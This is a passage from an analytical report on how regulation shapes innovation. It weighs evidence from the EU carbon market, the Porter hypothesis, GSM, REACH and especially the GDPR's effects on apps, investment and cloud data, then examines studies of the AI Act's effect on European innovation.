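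The law allowed a better comparison because it applies to plants above a certain size rather than to whole companies. A glassworks needs permits only if it can melt more than 20 tonnes a day, so a regulated company may be no larger or more inventive than an unregulated one. Calel and Dechezleprêtre matched 3,428 regulated firms with 4,373 unregulated ones in the same country and industry that had similar sales, age and patent records. The two groups also had similar numbers of employees, although the researchers had not matched them on employment. Low-carbon patenting in the two groups followed the same path until 2005 and then diverged.

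From 2005 to 2009, the matched regulated firms filed 316 low-carbon patents, 36% more than the estimated 232 they would otherwise have filed. The plausible range for that increase is 20% to 69%. If the effect was the same for the regulated firms without a good match, the market added 183 patents in all, less than a third of the naive estimate.

Those 183 patents were fewer than 1% of the low-carbon patents that companies filed at the European Patent Office in those years, and they account for only about 2% of the surge after 2005. Calel and Dechezleprêtre also looked at 12,000 firms that probably supplied technology to the regulated companies or bought it from them, and found no convincing evidence that these firms responded. So the law changed what the regulated companies invented but hardly affected the overall direction of technology.

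The carbon market did not crowd out other research. The matched firms' other patents rose by 1.9%, far less than the 36% rise in low-carbon patents, but this comes to 305 patents, more than three times the number of extra low-carbon ones. Low-carbon inventions therefore grew from about 1.4% to 1.9% of these firms' patents. The growth in unrelated patents may mean that the carbon market made the firms more inventive in general. Many of them received their permits free and made windfall profits, which could have made research easier to fund. Or the firms may have been growing for some reason the matching missed, in which case part of the low-carbon increase was not caused by the market either.

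The small overall effect is less surprising given how weak the incentive was. A permit cost around €10 on average from 2005 to 2009, and nearly nothing for much of that time. Power companies could also cut emissions cheaply without inventing anything, by running their gas-fired plants more and their coal-fired ones less. Estimates put the market's total reduction in carbon dioxide emissions at 50 to 100 million tonnes a year in its first phase, and the reduction from this switching at 26 to 88 million.

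American power companies had responded in much the same way to an earlier market for sulphur dioxide permits, meeting the limits largely by burning coal with less sulphur. Patents for sulphur control fell steeply after the market replaced traditional regulation in 1995. A price lets companies choose the cheapest way to reduce a harm, which is often one they already know. This is good for society in the short run, but it means a price can reduce the harm while doing little to steer invention.

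### Does regulation repay its cost?

These studies also bear on the three versions of the Porter hypothesis. Fuel prices changed the direction of car research but left its total about the same, as the narrow version predicts. The carbon market and the car standards seem to have prompted inventions that companies would not otherwise have made, as the weak version predicts. The strong version claims that companies end up richer, which none of the three studies measured.

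Meyers and de Streel reach a similar verdict on the wider literature. They find reasonable evidence for the narrow and weak versions and call the strong one more controversial, though they say that some meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, support it. The two works they cite for this support the strong version less than they suggest. The meta-analysis, by Zhang and colleagues (2024), is about green innovation, so it supports the weaker versions. The other work, by Wang and colleagues (2019), is about "green productivity" in the industries of richer countries. Such measures usually credit an industry for polluting less, so they can rise while its profits fall. Meyers and de Streel also cite a contrasting 2015 review by Xavier Demeulenaere, which found the evidence inconclusive at best.

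Later research on the carbon market offers better support. Several studies, including one by Colmer and colleagues (2023), found that the market cut regulated firms' emissions and had either no significant effect on their economic performance or a positive one. These findings are enough to reject the prediction that the market would ruin European industry, but they do not show that regulation generally pays for itself, especially since so many permits were free.

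Studies of existing firms can also miss part of the cost of regulation. Calel and Dechezleprêtre mention one American finding that environmental regulation increased investment in existing plants, and another that it discouraged companies from opening new ones. A researcher who followed only established plants would see the investment but miss the plants that were never built. The same could happen with AI, because start-ups that a rule deters leave no accounts to study.

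According to Meyers and de Streel, tests of the Porter hypothesis have often found the pattern described earlier, in which a rule can be too loose or too strict to encourage innovation. This could explain some of the disagreement, since two researchers may both be right if one studies a mild rule and the other a harsh one. It also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because supporters can say any failed rule was too loose or too strict. To guide lawmakers, the theory would have to identify the right level of strictness in advance, which is difficult even for pollution.

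### Rules that pick a standard

In the 1980s European engineers developed GSM, a common standard for digital mobile phones, with close involvement from Finland's Nokia and Sweden's Ericsson. The EU then required its use, while the United States let several standards compete. Meyers and de Streel argue that the mandatory standard gave Nokia and Ericsson a market large enough to become world leaders in network equipment in the 1990s, while companies elsewhere faced fragmented markets.

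The explanation is plausible, because a phone is worth more when it works on every network and a company is more willing to invest when it knows which technology will win. But this is a single case without a control group, and the two companies had helped to design the standard, so they may have succeeded because they were already good at mobile technology. Europe got a working system sooner, but competition in the fragmented American market allowed the American company Qualcomm to develop a rival technology called CDMA. The third-generation networks that followed GSM, including Europe's, used a form of it.

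GSM also solved a coordination problem, which is not the main problem the AI Act addresses. Phone companies all stood to gain from a common standard and only had to agree on one. A company that sells an unfair hiring program does not gain from making it fairer if the employer is satisfied, so it has to be forced or paid to do so. GSM is more comparable to the technical standards that spell out how to comply with the Act, since agreeing on those could also help the whole industry.

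The EU's common charger rule requires phones and many other devices sold there to have a USB-C charging port. Apple opposed the plan, and critics feared that it would make better connectors harder to introduce. Meyers and de Streel reply that no better connector seems to have appeared elsewhere, and that the rule has reduced uncertainty for makers of devices and accessories.

That is only mildly reassuring, because phone makers sell the same models in many countries, so a connector that is illegal in Europe is a poor investment everywhere. If the rule discouraged a better design, it probably did so worldwide, leaving no unaffected market where the design could appear. A difference-in-differences study would fail for the same reason. Any loss is small in this case, because USB-C works well and a slightly better plug would be worth little. A rule that froze the design of AI systems at an early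 stage could do far more harm.

REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, requires companies to supply safety information about the chemicals they make or import, and it restricts some of the most dangerous ones. Meyers and de Streel say it arguably helped European producers by setting their products apart from cheaper, lower-quality Chinese ones, but they add that it has been heavily criticized and raised costs for many chemical firms. They give no figures for either effect. Even if European producers did gain, the law might only have kept competitors out, which can raise profits without leading to safer chemicals. REACH is therefore weak evidence that regulation can steer technology until someone shows what companies invented because of it.

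A rule can also redirect technology without creating the domestic industry that politicians hoped for. Carbon pricing helped some promising European companies, but Meyers and de Streel note that China now dominates many green technologies. Where a solar panel comes from makes no difference to the climate. Likewise, a fair hiring program from California would protect European applicants just as well as one from Berlin would.

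### How far this carries over to AI

Environmental rules had an advantage that the AI Act mostly lacks, because regulators can measure emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same everywhere, so lawmakers can set a limit, see how companies respond and adjust it. Meyers and de Streel point out that digital laws pursue several aims at once, such as privacy, security and fundamental rights, which can conflict and can rarely be measured with a single figure. An auditor can still count how often a hiring program rejects equally qualified women and men and compare the difference with a limit, but no one has a similar measure for the loss of dignity when software watches a pupil's face.

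Measurement also affects the incentive to keep improving. Under a carbon price, every tonne of emissions a company avoids saves it money. The AI Act's high-risk duties work more like a pass-or-fail test. A provider that has passed gains nothing under the Act by making its system twice as fair. And because many of the duties concern documents and procedures, a company may satisfy them by hiring people who write good documentation, much as carmakers designed cars to do well in laboratory tests.

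The other advantage was that clean substitutes existed or were clearly on the way. Some AI products, such as the emotion-reading tutor, also have an obvious substitute, but the most capable general-purpose models don't, because developers do not yet know how to build one that is equally capable and reliably safe. A rule that requires something nobody can yet make steers research only if companies believe the research can succeed in time.

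Digital products also change faster than cars. The standards that encouraged electric cars gave manufacturers a fixed target years ahead. A target set that far ahead for AI might cover products that no longer exist by the time it takes effect, but if lawmakers keep revising the target, companies have little to plan for. Postponing a deadline also has drawbacks, as the 130-gram limit showed. Meyers and de Streel worry that the delay to the AI Act could encourage companies to work slowly on future technical standards in the hope of another delay.

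They give a less convincing warning from the car industry, saying that the long transition to the EU's ban on combustion engines left manufacturers more preoccupied with cheating on emissions tests than with meeting the challenge. But Volkswagen's cheating came to light in 2015, and the Commission did not propose the ban until 2021. The scandal does show that companies may cheat on a test when their product falls short, whatever the deadline, which is a serious concern for a law under which many providers assess themselves.

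Meyers and de Streel (September 2026) think regulation is more likely to hold back innovation in digital markets than in environmental ones. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the project's supporters, have an obvious interest in lighter digital rules, though no supporter is responsible for the conclusions. But Meyers and de Streel also reject general deregulation and praise rules that force large platforms to open up to competitors, which Amazon is unlikely to want. Their reasons for doubt hold up even if readers distrust the sponsors, because dignity is clearly harder to measure than carbon dioxide. The conclusion that digital rules do more harm than good needs separate evidence, and much of the evidence in the paper concerns the GDPR.

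It will also be harder to tell whether the AI Act has steered technology. Calel and Dechezleprêtre could count low-carbon inventions only because examiners at the European Patent Office had labelled some 50,000 of its more than 2.5 million patents as low-carbon. Labelling AI inventions by whether they respect people's rights would be far more contentious, since the same facial recognition patent could help a disabled child or a police state. The carbon market also left some similar companies unregulated because their plants were slightly too small. The AI Act has no such size threshold for its bans and high-risk duties, and it covers foreign providers that sell in Europe, so researchers will struggle to find comparable companies that do not have to comply.

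## What the GDPR did to apps, investment and competition

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is the closest precedent for the AI Act that researchers have had years to study. The same institutions wrote it for the same market. It also applies to foreign companies that serve Europeans, leaves enforcement to national authorities and caps fines at 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. Lawmakers defended it in similar terms, treating trust in recital 7 as a condition for the digital economy to develop. They adopted it in April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018.

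Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, to collect, store or use personal data. It must specify the purpose in advance, keep no more data than that purpose requires and report data breaches to the regulator within 72 hours. People can ask to see, correct or delete what a company holds about them.

The GDPR affects far more businesses than the AI Act does. Nearly every firm holds personal data, if only about its own staff, and regulators have fined restaurants as well as Meta. The GDPR also bans almost nothing outright. *Innovation and the GDPR*, by Martin and von Grafenstein, explains that companies can use data in nearly any way if they have a legal basis and protect people's rights. The GDPR is therefore a better guide to the AI Act's high-risk duties, which set conditions for legal products, than to the Act's bans.

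### Why the effects are hard to isolate

Garrett Johnson's *Economic research on privacy regulation* (2023) describes three problems that affect nearly all research on the GDPR: companies unaffected by the law are hard to find, regulators enforced it unevenly, and the law removed some of the data researchers need.

Researchers can't easily compare companies under the GDPR with similar companies outside it, as they did with the carbon market, because the law also affects companies outside Europe. A Canadian online shop that ships to France has to follow it, and some global companies gave all their customers the same protection. If the law also changed what American companies did, a comparison between Europe and America will understate its effect. The comparison will also mix the GDPR's effect with the effects of anything else that happened in only one of the two places after May 2018.

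Weak enforcement makes studies of the GDPR's effects hard to interpret. Just before the GDPR applied, a European visiting a European news site received an average of about 87 third-party cookies, small files that let advertisers and other outside companies track people across the web. The number fell to about 32 just afterwards, then rose to about 58, according to research that Martin and von Grafenstein cite. Johnson reports that regulators repeatedly complained about websites and their advertising partners but did not fine them until the end of 2020. Stricter enforcement might have brought both more privacy and higher costs than the early studies found.

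The third problem is that people who refuse tracking disappear from the statistics. Suppose the same 1,000 people visit an online shop before and after the law, but 100 of them refuse tracking afterwards. The shop's software will record a 10% fall in visitors even though all 1,000 still visit.

Samuel Goldberg, Johnson and Scott Shriver studied websites that use Adobe Analytics, a tool for counting visits and sales. Recorded page views and online revenue fell by about 12% after the GDPR, but part of that drop could be due to users who refused consent and were no longer counted. The researchers estimated how large that part could be and concluded that real activity by EU users fell by at least about 0.5%, because marketing had become less effective. The true loss therefore lies between about 0.5% and 12%. Studies with other traffic data have found anything from little change to a 15% fall.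 A critical article on the GDPR in Silicon Continent says that web traffic and tracking fell by 10–15%, without mentioning that some of the missing visitors may have kept visiting unrecorded.

### A third of the apps on Google Play

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. The store offered 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017, and that number fell by almost a third within a year. The number of new apps entering the store fell by 47%. Some of the researchers received funding from the German state of Baden-Württemberg.

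The study had no real comparison group. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did 38% to 50% of apps by developers in six other countries, including India, Japan and Russia. Janßen and colleagues take this to mean that the GDPR affected developers everywhere, but an unrelated cause would have produced the same pattern.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) suggested such a cause. In 2018 Google began the first large clean-up in its store's ten-year history, removing apps that were out of date or that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. On one day in late March, eight weeks before the GDPR applied, the store lost 116,654 apps. Google probably deleted them, since thousands of developers are unlikely to have made the same decision overnight. The number of apps in Apple's store hardly changed around that time.

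Janßen and colleagues point out that 30% of apps asking for sensitive data left within a quarter, against 16% of other apps, and that the departing apps had received fewer updates. The GDPR could explain both facts, but Google's clean-up could explain them equally well, because it targeted the same kinds of app. The claim that the GDPR drove out a third of all apps is therefore unreliable.

The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google's policies, because entry also halved at Apple, where those policies had no effect. In 2019 the researchers surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The GDPR therefore probably prevented some apps from launching, but how much of the 47% fall it caused is unknown. Entry had started falling at both stores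 before May 2018, either because developers were anticipating the law or because the market was maturing.

### What the missing apps were worth

The apps that left Google Play had accounted for only about 3% of all use, so few people can have missed them. The more serious loss would be good apps that developers never launched. The number of new apps fell by 47% after the GDPR, and together they attracted 45% less use than earlier generations of new apps, relative to the number of Android users. This suggests that the missing apps would have been about as popular as the ones that were launched. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, they would mostly have dropped the unpopular ones, and use would have fallen by much less than the number of apps.

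Janßen and colleagues took a model of the app market before the GDPR and removed 47% of the apps at random, letting users switch to those that remained. In the model, consumers lost 32% of the value they got from apps. This is a long-run forecast for once every app on sale dates from after the GDPR, when fewer were launched, so users had not lost that much by 2019. The loss also depends on how well developers can predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps with at least 100,000 installations fell by 40%, less than the 47% fall in new apps overall, which implies that developers had some idea of what would sell. Allowing for this cuts the estimated loss to 17.5%.

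Neither estimate includes any privacy benefit from the GDPR, because in the model the remaining apps treat users' data as they did before. When the researchers added privacy to the model, users seemed to prefer apps that required more sensitive data. That may only mean that people like the features that need such data, such as a map that shows their location.

The researchers separately estimated the value of the privacy that users gained. The average app asked for 1.42 sensitive permissions before the GDPR and 1.32 afterwards. A typical person uses 45 apps, and earlier studies had put the annual cost of each permission to a user at $0.25 to $2.50. The gain is therefore worth $1.13 to $11.25 a year to each user, well below the $28.74 that the average user loses from having fewer apps.

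The comparison looks different with other reasonable figures.

| Change | Value per person per year |
|---|---|
| Fewer apps, if nobody can predict success | −$28.74 |
| Fewer apps, if developers can predict it slightly | about −$16 |
| Fewer sensitive permissions | +$1.13 to +$11.25 |
| Four of the GDPR's data rights, as valued by Polish students | +€78 |

The $16 figure is the first estimate scaled down to a 17.5% loss. The last row comes from a survey by Maciej Sobolewski and Michał Paliński, which Johnson describes. Before the GDPR applied, they asked university students in Poland what rights such as having their data deleted were worth to them, and the answers came to €6.50 a month. People often overstate what they would pay, and these rights cover much more than apps. But counting permissions also leaves out a lot, including what companies do with data once they have it.

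The dollar figures for lost apps are also shaky. Janßen and colleagues say they rely little on them because they had no good way to measure how users respond to prices, and they prefer to report the loss as a percentage. A percentage cannot be weighed against the value of privacy, so their study gives some reason to think that the GDPR reduced the choice of apps but cannot show that users were worse off overall.

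### Investors and start-ups

In 2021, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied the GDPR's effect on investment in technology start-ups. According to Silicon Continent, they found that the number of monthly venture capital deals in the EU fell by 26% relative to the United States and by 34% relative to the rest of the world. Compared with the United States, early-stage deals fell by 34% and deals for data-intensive start-ups by about 31%.

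The fall of a quarter in European start-ups' deals is relative to American deals, and Europe did not lose that many outright. Martin and von Grafenstein note that venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021, though the GDPR may have slowed that growth. The comparison can also exaggerate the loss if investors move money from Europe to America. If each region has 100 deals and ten move from Europe to America, Europe has 90 and America 110. European deals are then 18% lower relative to American ones, although Europe has lost only 10%.

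The same economists, with Mario Leccese, later studied who was investing, using data on deals from 2014 to 2019 (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*). After the GDPR took effect, the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to deals in American start-ups. Deals led by EU investors fell by 13%, which could have been due to chance. Deals with both European and American investors became about 37% more likely, mostly because Americans joined deals led by Europeans. Data Catalyst, a technology policy group, supported two of the four researchers.

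This pattern suggests that uncertainty deterred investors more than the cost of compliance did. A start-up that has to spend €100,000 on compliance is worth less to any investor, local or foreign. But a foreign investor finds it harder to judge what an unfamiliar law requires, and a local partner can help with that. Jia and colleagues point out that in 2018 nobody could be sure which products complied, because the courts had hardly tested the rules and large platforms were still changing their own policies.

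### Less data in the cloud

Lawmakers intended the GDPR to make companies keep less personal data. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare about 37,000 firms that used data centres only in Europe or only in the United States, allowing for their industry and earlier cloud use. Johnson identifies the provider as Microsoft, and one of the researchers works for Microsoft Research. By the second year after the GDPR took effect, European firms were storing 26% less data than comparable American firms and doing 15% less computing.

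Cloud use was growing on both continents, but faster in America. European firms therefore ended up storing about a quarter less data than they would have if they had kept pace with American firms, but they had not deleted a quarter of their files. For example, if a European and an American firm each stored 100 gigabytes in 2018, and the American firm had 200 gigabytes two years later, the European one would have had 148.

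Martin and von Grafenstein do not accept this as evidence about the GDPR. AI needs a lot of storage and computing, and investment in it more than doubled in the United States between 2018 and 2020 while stagnating in Europe. They also find it implausible that manufacturers reduced their storage more than software companies, which presumably hold more personal data. The two groups of firms had followed the same path before May 2018, but that timing fits the AI boom as well as the GDPR. The boom could also have drawn venture capital to data-intensive American start-ups, which would explain part of what Jia and colleagues found.

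Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR made storing data 22% more expensive for the average European firm. Because firms spend much more on computing than on storage, the combined cost of the two rose by only about 4%. Storage and computing are a small part of what firms spend, so total production costs rose by 0.6% in software, 0.2% in other services and 0.1% in manufacturing. The increase across all the industries studied comes to €18.1 billion a year, or about €40 for each person in the EU.

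### Is less data a loss?

If European firms do store 26% less data because of the GDPR, both its critics and its defenders can cite the figure. Silicon Continent lists the reduction among the law's unintended effects, while Johnson counts it as the intended one. Since the GDPR requires companies to keep only the data they need, a reduction in storage counts against the law only if there is some evidence that the data was useful.

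The cloud records show how much data firms kept, but not what it contained. Firms may have stopped keeping useless old customer records that hackers could steal, or they may have given up data that would have helped them develop a better medicine. The small rise in production costs suggests that most firms could manage without the data, but it doesn't include the value of products that firms never invented because they lacked that data.

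People can disagree about a loss even when they know what was lost. A small Spanish company told Silicon Continent that its database of 300,000 business contacts shrank to 15,000 on the day the GDPR took effect, because it needed explicit consent. The company lost 95% of the businesses it could approach, but people at those businesses may have been glad to receive less sales mail, a benefit that a study of only the company's accounts would miss.

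A better test of steering is whether the GDPR reduced the uses of data that lawmakers most wanted to discourage. It did badly on this test, because online tracking, which had caused much of the public concern, largely recovered. Medical research seems to have suffered, though few people wanted to discourage it. Martin and von Grafenstein cite a Nordic research group that spent more time on GDPR compliance than on research during a three-year project. They call such an outcome "deeply ironic, even perverse".

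Advertising companies could afford consent software and were willing to exploit grey areas that regulators tolerated. Hospitals and universities had less money, were more afraid of breaking the law and faced stricter rules because health data is especially sensitive. However, the evidence on medical research consists mostly of individual cases, and some of it points to causes other than the GDPR. A study of Finnish research based on patient registries found that a later national law, rather than the GDPR, reduced such research.

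Privacy improved in some ways. About 5% to 15% of people refuse online tracking when websites ask, and many of them had no easy way to refuse before. The share of new apps that asked for sensitive data fell from about 50% to 44%, although part of that fall continued an earlier trend. Johnson acknowledges that economists may have neglected the GDPR's intended benefits, which are harder to measure than its costs.

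### Small firms and large ones

Evidence from the GDPR mostly supports the prediction that compliance costs would be hardest on small firms. Demirer and colleagues found that the cost of data rose less for larger firms. A study that Johnson reviews found that British industries that received more attention from the privacy regulator had 12% fewer new firms and 13% more closures. Another study he reviews, of nearly 267,000 European and American firms, found no clear effect on profit margins overall but a fall of 1.9% in data-intensive industries such as banking.

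The GDPR also helped some of the companies that European politicians most wanted to restrain. In the weeks after it took effect, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology companies for tasks such as advertising and measuring traffic, and they tended to keep the biggest ones. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that this made the market 17% more concentrated. Silicon Continent names Google and Facebook as the main winners, though Google did lose some business in this period, but less than its smaller rivals. The effect on concentration weakened as websites went back to their old suppliers.

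Decarolis and Firullo (2025) argue in *Unlocking growth* that large firms can also be at a disadvantage, because many small firms do not comply and regulators rarely check them. Amazon funded their work, and this conclusion suits a large company, but it is plausible. In a survey by Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, nearly 80% of companies had not fully implemented the GDPR after six years. A small firm that ignores the law saves money, but its customers get less protection than the law requires.

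The experts Decarolis and Firullo interviewed said that the continuing work of interpreting the law cost them more than software and security. The cost of that work depends little on a firm's size, which helps explain why small firms struggle. The finding also suggests that the AI Act's templates and simplified forms for small firms will help only if they settle what the law means.

### More updates, fewer novelties

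Knut Blind, Crispin Niebel and Christian Rammer studied innovation more directly, through a large survey of German firms. In 2019, 35% of firms said the GDPR had complicated innovation, and fewer than 5% said it had helped. Yet total innovation did not fall, at least until 2020. Sales of incremental innovations, which are new to the firm but already on the market, rose by 1.8%, while sales of radical innovations, which are new to the market, fell by 0.9%. Martin and von Grafenstein, who review this study, say the shift came mainly from smaller, younger and knowledge-intensive firms.

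Blind and his colleagues think that, much as the Porter hypothesis predicts, firms that had to reorganise their data noticed ways to improve their products. Martin and von Grafenstein suspect that many of these improvements were just compliance changes. If a firm rewrites its booking software so that it can delete customers' records, it can report a new product, but customers may not pay any more for it. This would explain why even firms that complained about the GDPR sold more incremental innovations. Some of these changes are still valuable because they protect people, even if customers won't pay more for them.

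The effects Blind and his colleagues found are small, but they could add up if they last. In Bitkom's surveys since 2020, at least 56% of companies said each year that the GDPR had made them abandon or not attempt an innovation project in the previous 12 months, and in one year all of them said so. The surveys don't measure how much was lost, since a company that dropped a newsletter counts as much as one that dropped a cancer study.

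One study of 11 large American financial companies found that those with more business in Europe later invested more in AI and made more money from it. The GDPR may have forced them to put their data in order, which AI also requires. The sample is too small to generalise from, and these very rich companies could use AI more freely in the United States. When the German research institute ZEW surveyed firms in the information industry in 2024, 24% said that the GDPR hindered or prevented their use of AI, up from 13% in 2020.

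### What follows for the steering argument

Online tracking is fairly good evidence for the claim that companies build profitable things regardless of the harm to society. Europe had privacy laws before 2018, but Johnson reports that regulators enforced some of them so little that companies could ignore them. Neither these laws nor concern for readers' privacy stopped news sites from loading dozens of tracking cookies. The sites cut the number when large fines seemed likely, then restored many of the cookies when the fines did not come.

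The cookie findings also show that a rule can change what companies do, but that the change may not last without enforcement. Foreign websites with few European visitors cut their cookies more than websites that depended on Europeans. They had little to gain from Europeans' data but risked a fine based on their worldwide revenue. The AI Act also bases its maximum fines on worldwide revenue, so it too may most influence large companies for which Europe is a minor market.

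The growth of the privacy-technology industry is the best evidence that the GDPR created something new. By 2023, 368 companies sold privacy technology, almost eight times as many as in 2017. Many of them help firms find out what data they hold, record consent and delete information on request. Engineers and investors therefore moved into products that protect privacy, which is what steering is supposed to achieve. Tools for analysing data without exposing it, for example while it stays encrypted, have been harder to sell.

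Europe hoped to lead this industry, but American companies dominate it. According to research cited by Martin and von Grafenstein, the causes are Europe's fragmented market and its weaker technology and venture capital sectors. The Brussels effect also hurt European firms by creating demand for the same products in North America, where start-ups could grow faster. American dominance matters little for privacy, but it is a discouraging precedent for politicians who expect the AI Act to create a European industry in trustworthy AI.

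The promised gain in trust has not appeared either. Martin and von Grafenstein found only one empirical study of whether the GDPR increased trust in companies that collect data, and it found no increase. Annual surveys of Norwegian students from 2018 to 2020 found no increase in how much control they felt over their data. If trust is to make Europeans adopt AI faster, the AI Act will have to increase trust, and there is no sign that the GDPR did so.

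Whether the GDPR has done more good than harm remains unsettled. In a review published in February 2026, Martin and von Grafenstein concluded that it significantly harms innovation in Europe, even though they rejected some of the best-known studies. They had expected to find little effect on innovation and originally called their paper "Much Ado about Little?". They did not put a value on the privacy that Europeans gained, so their conclusion covers only innovation.

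They also disagree about the remedy. Martin wants looser rules so that companies can collect, use and share data more easily. Von Grafenstein thinks the law already permits most useful research and that the main problem is uncertainty about what it means. If von Grafenstein is right, some of the lost innovation did nothing for privacy, because people abandoned projects that were legal. Clearer guidance could then revive those projects without weakening anyone's protection, and it could do the same for any AI products that companies drop because they misread the AI Act.

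## Studies of the AI Act's effect on European innovation

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave the Commission a report on European competitiveness in which he named regulation as one of the main causes of Europe's lag behind the United States. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) summarises the argument as a claim that the number of rules moves money and people from research to paperwork. Draghi also suggested that talent leaves for places with lighter rules, and in 2025 he called for a pause in part of the AI Act.

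Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who named the Brussels effect, took the opposite view a month after the report appeared. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, argues that strict European laws and lax American ones do not explain the gap. The United States has deeper advantages that Europe has not managed to reproduce. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* lists the four that Bradford discusses:

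- **A single market.** EU countries differ in law, politics and culture, and often apply even common EU rules differently, so expanding across Europe is expensive for a digital company.
- **Venture capital.** European start-ups depend heavily on bank loans, and banks avoid risky projects.
- **Tolerance of failure.** Bankruptcy law favours creditors in the EU and debtors in the United States, and European culture is more averse to risk.
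- **Immigration.** The EU has no common visa that lets skilled foreigners work and move freely among its member states.

The timing of Europe's lag in research spending supports Bradford's argument. From 2010 to 2022, European companies in computing and information services spent 15% to 18% as much on research as their American counterparts, according to Tomić and Dragičević. The ratio was already that low eight years before the GDPR applied in 2018, and it did not visibly change that year. Digital rules therefore cannot have created the gap, though they may have kept Europe from closing it. Rishabh and Shreeti, economists who have worked on the geography of AI for the Bank for International Settlements, find that AI firms are concentrated where venture capital flows in. This fits Bradford's second point, but investors also go where promising companies already are.

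Bradford's distinction between digital regulation and everything else is useful, but "everything else" includes other regulation, such as bankruptcy and immigration law. A founder who complains about European regulation may mean those laws, or employment law, rather than the GDPR. Bradford wants the EU to reform its investment and immigration rules and leave its digital rights unchanged, but concedes that digital rules sometimes impede innovation.

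One of Bradford's examples of a law that prompted innovation is weaker than it looks. After the GDPR, Apple let users stop apps such as Instagram from tracking them. Apple can still use the data those apps lose, which helps it sell personalised advertising. Users got more control, but part of Apple's gain came at its competitors' expense.

### How much of the gap comes from regulation

Tomić and Dragičević tried to estimate regulation's share of the gap in research and development spending between the EU and the United States. They used data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 to estimate how six factors affect this spending as a share of GDP, then calculated how much of the gap each factor accounts for. As a hypothetical example, if each extra percentage point of high-tech industry went with 0.04 points more research spending, and the United States had 12 points more high-tech industry, that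 would account for 0.48 points, or 48% of a one-point gap.

| Factor | Share of the EU–US gap |
|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
| Industry composition | 48% |
| Public research spending | 34% |
| Venture capital | 12% |
| Market integration | 8% |
| Strictness of regulation | 1.7% |

Regulation plausibly explains between −4% and just under 10% of the gap in research spending. The gap was 1.4% of GDP in 2023, so in an economy the size of the EU's, 1.7% of it is about €4 billion of research a year, and the top of the range is about €23 billion. Even at €23 billion, regulation would be a minor cause of the gap.

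In this calculation, though, Tomić and Dragičević measured regulation with the OECD's index of product market regulation, which tracks how far a country's rules restrict competition, for example by making it hard to enter an industry. The index was not designed to capture requirements like the AI Act's, such as what a company must document before it sells a grading program, so a low score is little evidence of what those requirements cost.

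The shares also add up to 155%. Tomić and Dragičević explain that the factors overlap, which is true but makes the 1.7% harder to interpret, because regulation might affect research partly through the other factors. For instance, if strict employment law keeps risky high-tech companies small, the calculation attributes the damage to industry composition.

*Why is Europe lagging behind in high tech sectors?*, a European Central Bank working paper by Bothner, Lopez-Garcia and colleagues, reports findings close to that example. High-tech projects fail often, and a company that must pay a lot to dismiss staff loses more from each failure. The paper compares investment across industries in 25 EU countries, mostly from 2004 to 2019, using three indicators: the general quality of government, the strictness of dismissal law and the ease of starting a business. If every country matched the best performer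 in the EU, high-tech industries' share of investment could rise by up to 7.9 percentage points. In 2021 that share was about 17% in the EU and 33% in the United States, so the change could close almost half the gap.

Regulation explains either about 2% of Europe's lag or up to half of it, depending on what researchers count as regulation and which gap they measure. Even the higher figure is not evidence against the AI Act. The indicators behind it include corruption and the rule of law, and nobody proposes repealing digital rules to improve those. An EU law that applies in all 25 countries also cannot explain why some invest more than others.

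### Patents before and after three laws

Tomić and Dragičević also looked at how patent applications changed after particular laws. From 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office, they picked out the technologies targeted by the GDPR, by the AI Act and by the Green Deal, a programme of climate laws and investment that the EU announced in December 2019. The table shows how the average number of applications per year changed.

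| Law and technology | Before | After | EU | US | Rest of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: computer security and cryptography | 2015–17 | 2019–22 | +22.6% | +47.4% | +40.4% |
| Green Deal: climate technology | 2016–18 | 2019–21 | +20.2% | +3.2% | +24.7% |
| AI Act: core AI | 2016–20 | 2021 | +97.9% | +78.6% | +102.3% |

European patenting did not fall after any of these laws, and it grew faster than American patenting in climate technology and AI. Tomić and Dragičević conclude that these cases do not support the popular belief that regulation kills innovation. Patenting grew faster in the rest of the world than in the EU in every row, so they go too far when they add that the EU did not lag behind other comparators.

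A more basic problem with the AI comparison is that its "after" period is the single year 2021. The Commission proposed the Act in April of that year, and lawmakers adopted it in 2024. Much of the research behind patent applications from 2021 must have begun before anyone outside the Commission had read the proposal.

The large percentages could also reflect steady growth, without any change in 2021. If European AI patents had grown by 28% every year from 2016, the number in 2021 would be about 98% above the average for the previous five years. Steady growth of 23% would produce the American figure. European patents may therefore have been growing faster for some time. Consistent with this, Tomić and Dragičević still found an effect when they treated the law as having arrived three years earlier.

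Tomić and Dragičević interpret this as a sign that companies anticipated the Act. The Commission published an AI strategy in 2018, its expert group published ethics guidelines in 2019, and the Commission followed with a white paper in 2020, so companies could have seen the rules coming. To test the idea, they counted 17 EU policy documents on AI and found that the running total predicted AI patents much better than the date of the Act did. But officials also write more about a technology when it is taking off, so advances in machine learning could have produced both the patents and the documents.

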